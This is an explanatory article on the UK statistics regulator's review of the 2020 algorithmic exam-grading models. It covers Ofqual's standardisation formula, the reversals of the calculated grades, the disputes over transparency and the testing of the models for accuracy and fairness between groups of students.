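# The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the UK's 2020 exam grading models

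## The review and the grading models behind it

*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviews the statistical models used to grade students in place of school exams across the United Kingdom in 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, published the review on 2 March 2021. By then, all four UK countries had withdrawn the grades their models produced, under heavy public protest. The review's main conclusion was that public confidence depends as much on openness, communication and an understanding of what people will accept as on good technical design. This applies at every stage, from the decision to use a model through to appeals.

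A statistical model here is a set of assumptions and calculations that turns data into an estimate, and the OSR uses "algorithm" to mean much the same thing. The OSR did not set out to judge whether any of the bodies behind the 2020 grades had performed well or badly. It was more concerned that public bodies would now avoid statistical models for fear of a similar backlash. As a sign of this, it quoted England's Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, who told Parliament in January 2021 that the government would "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

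### Cancelled exams and teacher grades

Students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland normally sit GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded, and many university offers are conditional on them. Scotland has its own qualifications, of which the Higher is the best known. On 18 March 2020 ministers in England cancelled the summer exams to help slow the spread of the virus. Wales did the same that day, after talks between the government, the regulator and the exam board WJEC, according to Senedd Research's *Coronavirus* (2020). Scotland followed on 19 March. Students still needed grades by August to move on to sixth form, university or work, so each government directed a public body to oversee another way of awarding them: Ofqual in England, the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), Qualifications Wales, and CCEA in Northern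 Ireland. The OSR calls these four the qualification regulators.

The new arrangements used two judgements from each centre (the school or college that enters students for exams). The first was a teacher grade, officially called a "centre assessment grade" in England, which was the grade the centre thought a student would most likely have achieved if the exams had gone ahead. The second was a rank order of the centre's students in each subject, from strongest to weakest. In England, two members of staff, including the head of department, had to sign off the judgements, and centres were not allowed to disclose them to students or parents.

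Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains the reason for collecting both grades and rankings. A teacher who estimates every student's grade one too high still ranks them in exactly the right order. Earlier research suggested that teachers tend to err in this way. About half of their estimates matched the eventual grade, a third were too high and a sixth too low, while recent studies put the correlation between estimated and actual grades at 0.76 to 0.85. Most of that research concerned teachers' predictions for university applications, where the incentives are different, but Ofqual thought it reasonable to expect similar tendencies in 2020.

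Centres submitted more than five million teacher grades and rank positions in early June 2020, and Ofqual's first analysis confirmed the expectation. At A level, 13.9% of the teachers' grades were A*, compared with 7.7% of actual results in 2019. The share at A or better was 37.7%, compared with 25.2%, and the share at B or better was 64.9%, compared with 51.1%. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or better had moved by about one percentage point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had pictured how each student would do on a good day. This is reasonable for one student but produces too many high grades across a group. If ten students each have a 60% chance of an A, a teacher may fairly give all ten an A, but on average only six would get one in an exam.

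Ofqual used standardisation, a statistical adjustment of teacher grades, to make them consistent between centres and with earlier years. Ofqual said the key purpose was fairness within the 2020 cohort. Lockdown had left no time to train teachers to a common standard, and some centres had been more generous than others, so unadjusted grades would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict. The other purpose was to keep the value of a grade steady from year to year, as the minister had instructed. The *Summer 2020 results information pack* (2020) gave Welsh schools much the same explanation, and added the aim of avoiding extreme under- or over-estimates. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) noted in a statement on the 2020 grades that all four regulators had moderated teachers' estimates through models of this kind.

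### Ofqual's A-level model

Ofqual tested several models on earlier years' data and chose one it called Direct Centre Performance. The model predicts how many of each grade a centre should get in a subject, then distributes those grades down the centre's ranking of its students. Except where a centre has few entries in a subject, the calculation does not use the grades teachers submitted. Many students and parents could easily have missed this, since teachers had spent weeks producing those grades.

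Exam boards first pooled the centre's results in the subject over recent years (2017 to 2019 in Ofqual's illustration) and calculated what percentage of students had achieved each grade or better.

The exam boards then corrected for any difference in strength between the 2020 class and its predecessors, using average GCSE scores as the measure. They used a national table that split past students into ten bands by GCSE score and recorded how each band had gone on to do in the A-level subject. In Ofqual's illustration, 78.6% of the top band achieved an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band and 1.1% of the bottom one. The boards applied these rates to the centre's past students to predict the results they would have had if the centre had followed the national pattern, then did the same for the 2020 class. The correction was the gap between the two predictions, reduced if many students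 had no GCSE record.

For one subject at one centre, the formula is:

**P(k) = c(k) + r × [q(k) − p(k)]**

- k is a grade, and each term marked (k) is the percentage of students at that grade or better.
- P(k) is the prediction for the centre in 2020.
- c(k) is what the centre's past students actually achieved.
- p(k) is what the national pattern predicts for those past students from their GCSE scores.
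- q(k) is what the national pattern predicts for the 2020 class.
- r is the proportion of students with a usable GCSE record, from 0 to 1, taken from the past students or the 2020 class, whichever proportion is lower.

If r is zero, the centre gets its old distribution. Under the formula, a centre whose past students did worse than their GCSE scores suggested also carries that shortfall into 2020, because the shortfall is part of c(k) and nothing later removes it. A centre that used to beat the national pattern keeps its advantage in the same way.

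The boards then assigned grades down the rank order so that the results matched the prediction, P(k), as closely as whole numbers of students allowed. Ofqual stressed that no student's own GCSE results determined their grade. The calculation used those results only as part of the group's.

The grades at this point were provisional, because thousands of separate centre predictions would not necessarily add up to a sensible national result. To correct the total, the boards gave each student an imputed mark on a scale with 100 marks to a grade:

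**X = 100 × { g + [P(g) − (s − 0.5)/n] / [P(g) − P(g+1)] }**

Here X is the imputed mark, g is the number of the student's provisional grade (U is 0, E is 1, and so on up to 6 for A*), s is the student's place in the rank order and n is the size of the class. P(g) and P(g+1) are the centre's predictions for that grade and the grade above, written as proportions. P(g+1) is zero for an A*, which has no grade above it. This spreads students across the range of their grade, with those who only just earned it near the bottom. The boards then set one national boundary for each grade, at the mark that brought the country's results closest to a prediction based on the whole cohort's GCSE scores. Where a boundary moved, the students nearest to it changed grade first.

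### A worked example

In this invented example, a centre enters 20 students for an A level in 2020. Over the previous three years it entered 60, of whom none got an A*, three got an A and three were ungraded. The 2020 class has somewhat better GCSE results than the earlier classes. GCSE records exist for 95% of the past students and for 18 of the 20 current ones, so r is 0.9.

| Grade or better | Past results, c (%) | Predicted for past students, p (%) | Predicted for 2020 class, q (%) | Centre prediction, P (%) | Students at this grade or better: model | Students at this grade or better: teachers |
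|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 9.5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 36 | 30.4 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 68 | 65.4 | 13 | 15 |
| D | 85 | 86 | 90 | 88.6 | 18 | 19 |
| E | 95 | 96 | 97 | 95.9 | 19 | 20 |
| U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

For grade A, the sum is 5 + 0.9 × (15 − 10) = 9.5%. That is 1.9 students out of 20, so the top two in the rank order get an A. Working down the list this way leaves seven of the 20 students one grade below their teachers' judgement and none above it.

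The student ranked first was put down for an A* by her teachers. Each student makes up 5% of the class, so the midpoint of her slice is 2.5%. The prediction for A* is 1.8%, which is below that midpoint, so she receives an A. She would have kept her A* if the boards had used the GCSE-based prediction alone, which was 4%. The record of 60 other students lowered the prediction enough to change her grade. Outstanding GCSE results would not have prevented this. Even the top band in Ofqual's illustrative table had only a 36.1% chance of an A*, and as one of 18 students with a GCSE record, she accounts for about two of the four percentage points in q.

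Her imputed mark is 591 and the provisional boundary for an A* is 600, so the national adjustment could still raise her to an A* if it lowered the boundary to 591 or below. That change would not depend on her own work. At the other end of the list, the student ranked twentieth drops from an E to a U, largely because a few students at the same centre had failed in earlier years.

### The exception for small entries

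Past results are a poor guide when only a handful of students have taken a subject, and Ofqual accepted that no model could reliably predict grades for such groups. It therefore let teacher grades back in, by a rule that depends on an average of two numbers: n, the centre's entry in 2020, and m, its total entry over the past years in the data. The average is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number:

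**H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)**

If H is below 5, students receive their teacher grades. If H is above 15, only the statistical prediction is used. Between 5 and 15, the centre's distribution is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of (15 − H)/10 on the teacher grades and the rest on the prediction. H is set to zero for centres with no past results in the subject, so their students also receive their teacher grades.

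The thresholds are values of H, though they are easy to misread as class sizes. For a centre with three years of data and a steady entry, H is one and a half times the class size. At such a centre, only teacher grades are used in classes of three or fewer, and they have no influence in classes of ten or more. A class of eight has an H of 12, which gives teacher grades a weight of 30%. The invented class of 20 has an H of 30, so the exception does not apply to it.

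Because teachers' grades tended to be high, the exception was bound to raise results. Ofqual simulated the effect on 2019 data, assuming that generous teachers would move 30% of students up a grade. Thresholds of 5 and 15 raised the national share of A-level grades at A or better by 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for 1 and 10, and 1.51 for 10 and 20. Ofqual could have cancelled the increase by grading larger centres more severely, but decided against it because their students would have been disadvantaged by leniency shown to others.

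The effect varied widely by subject. About 70% of centres offering German fell below the lower threshold, and only 2% were graded on the statistics alone. The share of German grades at A or better rose by 13.3 percentage points from 2019. In psychology, where 71% of centres had enough entries to be graded on the statistics alone, the share rose by 0.5 points.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

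The other three models gave similar inputs different weights. In Scotland, according to SQA's *2020 Attainment Statistics* (2020), the SQA started with the centres' estimates and then moderated them statistically, whereas Ofqual's model set teacher grades aside for larger entries. Wales had evidence that England lacked, because its A-level students had sat AS exams the year before, which count for 40% of the full A level. WJEC's *Standardising grades summer 2020* (2020) explains that those marks would be a more significant factor than a centre's past results, so a Welsh student's A-level grade depended more on their own work. Many GCSEs had no such evidence, and for those WJEC had to rely on the centre's record. For Northern Ireland, the Office for Statistics Regulation describes broadly the same inputs as elsewhere: teacher grades, rankings, and the earlier attainment of the 2020 students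 or of previous cohorts at the centre. It found that a centre's history was a major input in all four countries for at least some qualifications.

### Results and reversals

Scotland published its results first, on 4 August 2020. The SQA had lowered about a quarter of teachers' estimates, and students and teachers began protesting at once. The First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, apologised on 10 August, and the next day the Scottish Government agreed to restore the teachers' estimates.

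That left the other governments defending similar models, with their own A-level results due on 13 August. On 12 August Williamson promised students in England that they could appeal using a mock exam result. Senedd Research's *Coronavirus changes to how A levels are awarded* (2020) recounts that the Welsh education minister, Kirsty Williams, changed the Welsh rules on the same day so that no A-level grade would fall below the student's AS grade.

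In England the model had lowered 39.1% of teacher grades at A level: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It had left 58.7% unchanged and raised about 2%. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the calculated grades (those students received after standardisation) were within one grade of the teachers' judgement, but a single grade still mattered to a student whose university offer depended on it. Nationally the results looked much as Ofqual had intended, with 27.6% of grades at A or better, compared with 25.2% in 2019.

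The protests were about individual students' results, not the national figures. The *Independent review summer 2020 arrangements award grades* (2020), which deals with Wales, describes students distressed by results that "bore no relation to their expectations and their abilities", and teachers who had to support them without understanding the results themselves. In England, Ofqual published criteria on 15 August for appeals based on mock exams and suspended them within hours.

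On 17 August Ofqual and Williamson gave way and agreed that students in England would receive their teacher grade, or the calculated grade if it was higher. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) confirmed the rule. Wales announced its reversal the same day. Welsh Government's *Examinations and assessments* (2020) explains that an A-level student there could also keep an AS grade if it was the highest of the three. Northern Ireland also reissued its grades using what centres had submitted. GCSE results in England came out on 20 August under the new rule, so GCSE students there never received a calculated grade lower than their teacher grade.

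The reversal brought back the rise that standardisation was meant to prevent. Under teacher grades alone, 37.7% of A-level grades in England were A or better, 12.5 percentage points more than in 2019. The final share was at least that high, since students kept any calculated grade that was higher than their teachers', but it cannot have been much higher, because the model had raised so few grades. In Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2021), the researcher Tom Benton argued that the increase is what one would expect from giving students the benefit of the doubt in a year with more doubt than usual. If he is right, the inflation could have happened without teachers being careless or dishonest, and it would probably have happened under any system that settled uncertain cases in the student's favour.

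## Transparency and outside scrutiny

The OSR at first treated the 2020 models as largely outside its remit. On 12 August, the day before A-level results, it responded to enquiries about its role with a public statement. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) said that it does not regulate how public bodies use models in their operations, and would not normally examine what a model meant for individual results. It did expect the qualification regulators to follow the Code of Practice for Statistics, which sets principles for producers of official statistics, and to publish their methods along with the results. It said it had supported their decisions not to publish earlier.

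Two days later the Royal Statistical Society (2020), the professional body for statisticians in the UK, asked the OSR to go further. The Society's president, Deborah Ashby, and a vice-president, Sharon Witherspoon, asked it to examine whether the models and the process behind them had met the Code's standards of quality and trustworthiness. The Society did not want individual grades reopened. In June, before anyone had seen a calculated grade, it had already suggested such a review to MPs.

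Ed Humpherson, the OSR's director general, agreed to a review on 18 August (Humpherson, 2020, *Review of statistical models used for grading 2020 exam results*). He thought it still had value even though England and Wales had dropped their calculated grades the day before. He promised findings in September, but the date slipped to October, then November, then March 2021. The last delay was partly to give the qualification regulators longer to comment on the draft.

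### The review's remit and evidence

The OSR asked how much the regulators' approach to developing and communicating their models had supported public confidence in the results, and how well the algorithms suited their purpose. It declined to judge individual results, government policy, the best way to award grades without exams, or compliance with other legal frameworks.

The review's aim also softened. In August Humpherson wrote that the OSR would consider how far the regulators had complied with the Code. By late October the official leading the work was saying that it was not meant "to apportion blame", according to the dated log in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020). The published review presents the four countries as case studies for other public bodies, although the Society had asked for something closer to a verdict.

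The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) says it drew on meetings with the four regulators and desk research on public documents. In a letter to Ofqual on the scope of the review, it said it also planned to meet others with an interest, and in November it held seminars with organisations that work on modelling and artificial intelligence. Four people provided technical oversight: the National Statistician, Ian Diamond; the statisticians David Hand and David Spiegelhalter; and David Norgrove, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority. The group had plenty of expertise but was not wholly independent of the OSR, because the UK Statistics Authority was the OSR's parent body.

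### Public confidence, accuracy and trustworthiness

The Code has three pillars. Trustworthiness concerns the people and organisations that produce statistics, and here the OSR looked especially at their openness. Quality means suitable data and methods, with thorough checks. Value is how far the models served the public good. The OSR acknowledged that the Code does not explicitly cover algorithms, but the review team used its principles to guide how they gathered and assessed evidence.

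Public confidence is people's willingness to accept a model's results and the decisions based on them, and an accurate model can fail to win it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's (OSR) *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) says that a backlash is now a real risk "regardless of how 'right' the algorithm may be". Trustworthiness means deserving trust, which does not guarantee getting it. Hand's *Trustworthiness of statistical inference* (2021) argues that trustworthy statistical tools make trust in their conclusions possible. In 2020, trustworthy conduct was evidently not enough, since the OSR found that all the teams had acted with honesty and integrity and the public still rejected their grades.

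People can have confidence in exam grades without understanding much about how they are set. The OSR thought that few people may know how statistics and expert judgement are used to set grade boundaries in a normal year, but that they accept the results because the process is well established. Even normal exam grades are not exact. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020) pointed out that markers vary and that students perform differently from day to day. A better explanation might therefore not have won public confidence in the 2020 models.

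Promoting public confidence was also a legal duty for Ofqual. In its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual (2025) says its separate statutory objectives to secure standards and to promote public confidence usually support each other. But they sometimes "pull in different directions", when holding standards steady produces results that the public finds unpalatable. In those cases, Ofqual sees its role as explaining the results and why standards matter.

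The OSR's list of reasons why confidence collapsed is best read as a regulator's informed judgement. The sources it listed do not include a survey of students or parents, which would have been the most direct way to find out. Comparing the four countries cannot settle the question either, because all four models failed and there is no successful one to compare them with. Even the Welsh A-level model, which relied more on students' own work, lasted only four days after results, though it may have been abandoned anyway because of events in Scotland and England. The OSR was suitably cautious in its findings, writing that more discussion of the models' limits "may have helped".

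Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, gave MPs a different explanation in September 2020. He said the fundamental mistake was to believe that calculated grades "would ever be acceptable to the public", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). He reasoned that students who each have an 80% chance of an A can all fairly regard themselves as A-grade students, but a model that reproduces normal results has to give one in five of them a B.

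If Taylor was right, earlier openness might only have made the protests start sooner. His explanation was convenient for Ofqual, since the minister had decided to use calculated grades. But the OSR also thought it was always going to be extremely difficult for a model to command public confidence, and the findings in its executive summary do not rule out his account.

### Publishing the method in advance

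The OSR found that the regulators had described their models to the public in general terms and published technical documents on results day, but had not released full details of the method beforehand. It attributed this to short timescales, a wish to avoid making students anxious, and concern that earlier release would affect the grades teachers submitted.

Ofqual's guidance for students and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), indicates how much people in England could learn about the model before results. It described the main steps in words, including the exception for small entries, but gave no formula. It also left out the thresholds for the exception, so a school with eight students in a subject could not tell how much its teachers' grades would count.

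Ofqual's board decided on 13 May to consult exam boards, but not the public, on the final details of the model, according to minutes quoted in Tes' *How Ofqual decided to keep quiet on grading algorithm* (2020). In July the Commons Education Committee called on Ofqual to publish the model "immediately to allow time for scrutiny", as quoted by HEPI, a higher education think tank. Scotland's independent review later found that the SQA's statistical approach "could have been more transparent earlier in the process", Tes reported.

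The OSR had given two reasons in August for supporting the regulators. Early publication might have influenced teachers' grades, and it might have led several organisations to rebuild the models and publish confusing estimates before the official results. The first reason no longer applied in England once centres had submitted their grades and rankings in June, two months before A-level results.

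The second reason applied for longer and had some merit. A school knew its own rank order and past results, so with the formula and the national tables it could have made a fair estimate of its students' grades. But this is an argument only for withholding the working formula. The Society accepted that Ofqual could not have produced a detailed algorithm before it had the centres' data to test one on. After that, the Society wanted an account of the alternatives, the evidence for each and the reasons for choosing between them. Ofqual could have supplied most of that without enabling anyone to calculate a grade.

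In March 2021 the OSR's review listed the lack of full advance publication among the key factors that had influenced public confidence. The review's executive summary does not mention that the OSR had supported the decision not to publish in full. It repeats the concern about teachers' grades as one of the regulators' reasons, but omits the fear of rival estimates, which was the OSR's other reason in August 2020.

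The two positions do not strictly conflict, because a decision can be sensible when it is made and still reduce public confidence. The OSR did not call this one wrong, and it remarked that having to communicate about a model while still developing it "inevitably made transparency difficult". The omission still matters, because the OSR was assessing a decision it had endorsed, and readers needed to know that to weigh the finding. The episode would also have made a useful lesson, because if the national regulator of statistics could think it reasonable to withhold the models in August 2020, other public bodies could easily make the same choice.

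### Admitting limits and uncertainty

Even a published formula would not have shown students how likely their grades were to be right. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) thought the regulators placed great confidence in the ability of models to predict a single grade for each student in each subject while also maintaining national standards, and did not fully communicate the uncertainty in the results. The OSR's announcement of the review, *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, singled out communicating uncertainty as the area where the regulators could have done more.

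A week before A-level results, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) acknowledged concern that the model could misjudge high-ability students whose expected results were out of line with their school's history, and pointed schools towards an appeal. The same article, as carried in FE News, conceded that a model "can never know" how an individual student might have performed on the day. The guidance for students was worded more confidently. It promised that exam boards would base any adjustments on evidence and that these would be "precisely determined" for each subject in each school.

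Neither text reported how often the model got a grade right. In *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, Duong complains that Ofqual had tested this but published the figures only on A-level results day, too late for any debate about whether they were good enough. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had acknowledged from the outset that calculated grades would be nowhere near as accurate as exams.

The OSR allowed for the shortage of time and resources. That shortage explains the late technical report better than it explains the missing caveat, which would have taken little time to write. Ofqual more likely omitted the caveat because it wanted universities and employers to treat the 2020 grades as equal to those of any other year, and its guidance assured them that they could. Publishing an error rate beforehand would have made that assurance harder to believe.

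Candour about the models' limitations would arguably have helped in the long run. Research published by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) on trust in official statistics recommends being open about limitations, partly because trust may suffer more if people discover hidden inaccuracies later. However, that recommendation concerns published statistics. A reader can treat an unemployment figure as approximate, but a student who needs an A for a university place gets little comfort from hearing that their B might be wrong, unless it can be corrected quickly. The OSR may have had this in mind when it suggested more public discussion of appeals alongside the limitations.

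### Challenge from outside experts

The OSR found that the regulators had drawn on expertise in qualifications and education, but that there was "limited professional statistical consensus" on the method. The regulators had not exposed the method to the widest possible range of experts, though the OSR again accepted that time was short. Ofqual did seek some outside advice through a technical advisory group and a symposium, both of which the OSR had praised in August.

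The Society had been raising three technical objections since the spring. The first was that teachers' grades were likely to be too high. Ofqual agreed, but the Society thought Ofqual should have collected each student's earlier exam results, coursework and mock results, which might have allowed it to adjust grades individually. Mock results would have been hard to use. When ministers later tried to base appeals on them, Ofqual was concerned, Taylor told MPs, that a valid mock exam "had no real credible meaning". Earlier exam results were a stronger option, and the model already used GCSE scores for whole groups of students.

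The second objection was that the model treated the rank order as if it contained no error. Teachers can usually identify their strongest and weakest students, but those in the middle are harder to rank. In the invented class of 20 described earlier, the student ranked sixth gets a B and the one ranked seventh gets a C. If their teacher could hardly separate them, which of them got the B was almost random. Statisticians have methods to account for such uncertainty, and the Society urged Ofqual to consider it.

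The Society's third concern was that centres' results might vary too much from year to year for the model to rely on them so heavily. Ofqual's guidance cited GCSE figures for 2015 and 2016, in which 90% of centres were classed as stable and 8.5% as unstable. This only partly answers the concern, which was about the whole spread of grades at a centre as well as the average. A school's average can hold steady even if it has one A* in some years and none in others, and for a very strong student there, the A* is what matters.

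After a first look at the published algorithm, the Society was not convinced that Ofqual had taken these points into account. It thought a better method might have given more weight to each student's own performance, and admitted that this could have meant a somewhat larger rise in grades. Advisers could not have removed the requirement to keep grades in line with earlier years, because it came from the minister, but an open discussion could at least have made its drawbacks clear to the public.

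The Society also tried to get independent statisticians onto Ofqual's advisory group, which it felt had too few members from outside government and the qualification regulators. It offered two of its Fellows, but Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The Society sent questions about the terms on 13 May, and the two Fellows never took part. In its letter of 14 August, the Society told the OSR that the agreement would have stopped them commenting "in any way on the final choice of the model" for some years.

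Taylor replied for Ofqual (2020) on 21 August that this was incorrect. He wrote that the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group, so that members could speak freely and see unpublished data, and that anyone could comment on the model once Ofqual had published it. He also said that the Society had received an answer to its concerns on 3 July. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020) accepted that their Fellows could have discussed whatever Ofqual chose to publish. Their objection was about what it did not publish, such as how the limit on grade inflation was set, and by whom. The 3 July answer had taken 51 days and, in their account, did not address the terms of the agreement.

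Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020), which Ofqual has released, supports part of each side's case. It defines confidential information as information "of whatever kind" about Ofqual that Ofqual supplies for the project, but excludes anything that becomes public and anything the signatory knows or works out independently. A signatory could therefore have criticised the published model, as Taylor said. For five years from the date of the agreement, which is 31 March 2020 on the released copy, they could not have revealed unpublished discussions of why Ofqual chose that model. Ashby and Witherspoon were right about that, although their first letter overstated the restriction.

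Another clause barred signatories from even disclosing that they were involved without Ofqual's written consent, which fits poorly with Taylor's assurance that members could comment publicly on the process in general terms. The clause may have mattered little in practice, since Ofqual published the names of the group's members.

Outsiders got more information about the model once its grades no longer counted. Taylor wrote in August that Ofqual was exploring how to open the full data set to researchers so that they could test other approaches. Ofqual later published computer code for the model so that others could evaluate it. Education Business reported that this version was written to guide the exam boards, which were responsible for the final code that produced the grades.

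## Testing for accuracy, fairness and public acceptance

In April and May 2020, long before outsiders could test the model, Ofqual worked with technical experts from across the sector to try out candidate models on old results, then checked the leading ones for bias between groups of students. The chosen model did well in both tests, but the public rejected its grades in August.

A grading model has to be accurate and fair across groups of students. It also has to give each student a plausible grade and produce results that the people affected accept. Ofqual tested plausibility and acceptance much less thoroughly than accuracy and group fairness.

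### Accuracy on past results

There were no 2020 exam results to check predictions against, so Ofqual used each model to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' data and compared the predictions with the actual grades.

Ofqual had already ruled out two kinds of model. A single national adjustment would have ignored real differences between centres. Predicting each student's grade from their own earlier results would have been too unreliable, because the correlation between earlier attainment and results is only 0.57 to 0.71 for A levels and as low as 0.34 for some GCSEs. Ofqual also thought that overriding teachers' rankings with such predictions would be close to profiling. The remaining models predicted the spread of grades at each centre and used teachers' rankings to assign those grades to students.

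Ofqual compared 11 grading models. Three started from each exam centre's past results, five used regression to estimate students' marks from their earlier attainment, and three estimated the probability of each grade. The main measure was how often the predicted grade exactly matched the real one. In the first round, which covered four A levels and four GCSEs, the three models based on past results performed well, and two of the others came close. The Direct Centre Performance model was also easier to apply consistently across four exam boards and up to 157 qualifications.

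Ofqual's headline figure for the chosen model was that more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A levels, excluding centres with fewer than ten entries in the subject. At GCSE, 12 of 22 subjects exceeded 90%, and English language, English literature and mathematics reached at least 99%.

"Within one grade" is a generous standard because it counts a predicted B as a success whether the student actually got an A, a B or a C. Ofqual plotted the exact-match rates on a scale that stops at 80%, which implies that at least a fifth of students would have received the wrong grade even in the best-predicted subject.

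The test also had an advantage that the real model would not have. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual put each centre's students in order of the marks they went on to achieve in the 2019 exams. The results that the model was trying to predict therefore supplied part of the prediction. Ofqual wrote that the only limitation of this substitute was that some students had tied marks. That understates the problem, because with a perfect rank order, the total error at a centre depends only on how many of each grade the model predicts:

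**E = Σ |M(k) − A(k)|**

- E is the total error, counted in grades.
- M(k) is the number of students the model puts at grade k or better.
- A(k) is the number who actually achieved grade k or better.
- Σ means adding up the differences for every grade.

This calculation cannot show whether teachers ranked a student in the wrong place. In the earlier invented class of 20, the model awarded two As, four Bs, seven Cs, five Ds, one E and one U. Suppose exams would have produced three As, four Bs, seven Cs, four Ds, one E and one U. With a perfect rank order, 17 of the 20 students would get the right grade. If teachers had swapped the students who would have come sixth and ninth, only 15 would. Ofqual's test could not have detected those two extra errors, and the within-one-grade score would be 100% in both cases.

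The choice of model was probably still sound, since every candidate model benefited from the same rank orders. The accuracy figures are less reliable. Some features of the test lowered the measured accuracy. It left out the special treatment of small entries, and for most GCSEs it had less past data than the real model would use, which Ofqual thought might have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. But Ofqual had no measure of how much teachers' ranking errors would reduce accuracy.

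Ofqual also compared the exact-match rates with the reliability of ordinary marking, meaning the chance that an examiner's marks lead to the same grade as a senior examiner's. It found the two broadly comparable "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct". The technical report's executive summary, which is all that many readers would have read, makes the same comparison without that condition.

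Ofqual opposed giving teachers' grades more weight partly because nobody could test such a model without equivalent grades from earlier years. This concern was reasonable, but it applied equally to the teachers' rankings, which the model Ofqual used relied on for all but the smallest entries. Ofqual based its case for trusting the rankings on research into teachers' predictions in normal years.

### Individual results and appeals

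The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found clear examples of good quality assurance. Centres had detailed guidance on the data to supply, and the regulators analysed the results extensively, though mostly as totals. There was little human review of individual grades before results day, and the regulators expected appeals to deal with any problems. When results came out, the media focused on students whose grades were far below their teachers' judgement. The OSR considered complaints about these grades predictable and said that developers should explore such cases as part of quality assurance.

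In England the model lowered about 3.5% of A-level results by two grades or more. That was roughly 25,000 of some 718,000 entries, and about 1,400 of them fell by three grades or more. Ofqual had provisional A-level data from the exam boards about a week before results day. That left little time to investigate 25,000 cases, but enough to list them and examine the most extreme.

It is less clear what a reviewer could have done about the large reductions. Some were at centres whose teachers had submitted grades far above their centre's past results, so a large reduction was not always a mistake. The rules also gave nobody a basis for replacing one student's calculated grade with a better one. Even so, such a review would have shown Ofqual and ministers what newspapers were likely to report the next day.

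Appeals could not easily fill the gap, because the original design excluded most of the cases that needed them. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) sets out the formal direction of 31 March 2020, in which Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, asked Ofqual for an appeals process that would check whether the exam boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly. Ofqual's April consultation proposed much the same, with schools and colleges raising questions on their students' behalf. A strong student given an implausibly low grade therefore had no obvious grounds for appeal if the data and calculation were correct. Ofqual had shifted its position somewhat by August, when it pointed schools with unusually able students towards an appeal.

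Students could also sit an exam in the autumn, but this was little help to anyone hoping to start university that year. A Department for Education official had warned in March 2020 that students who wanted to resit would in practice need to take a year out, according to Ofqual's 2025 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

Ofqual's model produced implausible results for some individual students, and the independent Welsh review found the same complaint in Wales, even though A-level students' own AS marks counted for more there than any individual evidence did in England.

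### Fairness between groups

In the spring of 2020, ministers and officials were more worried about bias in teachers' grades than in the model. Oldroyd reports that they mainly feared these grades might be unfair to some students, including disadvantaged students and those from some minority ethnic backgrounds. Ofqual's small review of the research found mixed evidence of such bias, and Ofqual saw standardisation partly as a way to remove any that existed.

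Ofqual then checked whether the model itself would favour some groups. For a selection of subjects, it used regression to test whether the gap between each centre's predicted and actual results in 2019 was related to the characteristics of its students. These were sex, ethnicity, special educational needs, English as an additional language, eligibility for free school meals and neighbourhood deprivation. Ofqual controlled for the centre's size and its students' earlier attainment.

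The demographic make-up of a centre had small effects on the model's accuracy. In GCSE English language, each extra percentage point of girls at a centre was associated with an underprediction of 0.08 percentage points in the share of students at grade 4 or better. Ofqual found no statistically significant effect of ethnicity or free school meals on the chosen model's accuracy in that subject. The strongest effect it reported across the other subjects was in GCSE history, where ten percentage points more white students on free school meals was associated with an overprediction of 1.6 percentage points in a centre's share at grade 4 or better, which favoured a disadvantaged group.

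Ofqual also compared the model's predictions with normal year-to-year changes. When the share of girls at a centre rose by 20 percentage points, the share of English language students at grade 7 or better actually rose by about one point, but the model predicted a rise of only 0.4 points. Ofqual took the smaller predicted changes as a sign that standardisation would not widen attainment gaps, but they also suggest that the model was slow to reflect real change at a centre, which would have disadvantaged improving schools.

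On 21 July, Ofqual announced that its first analyses of the 2020 grades were reassuring. In a submission published by the UK Parliament, it said they suggested that the gaps between groups had "generally" not widened. In its August technical report, Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. The OSR reported that all four regulators had carried out equality analyses, on the premise that attainment gaps should not widen, and that the gaps had not widened.

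A model can leave the gap in grades between richer and poorer students unchanged and still treat many students unfairly. Suppose that exams would have given an A or better to 150 out of 1,000 poorer students and 300 out of 1,000 richer ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. A model that awards the same number of these grades to each group keeps the gap the same, even if 50 of the poorer students who receive one would not have earned it in an exam and 50 others who would have earned one miss out. Those who miss out might be the strongest students at schools with few past As, while those who gain might attend schools whose results would have fallen in 2020.

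In Ofqual's tests, predictions for A-level biology became less accurate as a centre's past results got worse. Ofqual said this did not indicate any disadvantage because the errors were not biased in either direction. That is true of the group on average, but a biology student at a low-attaining centre was still more likely to get the wrong grade.

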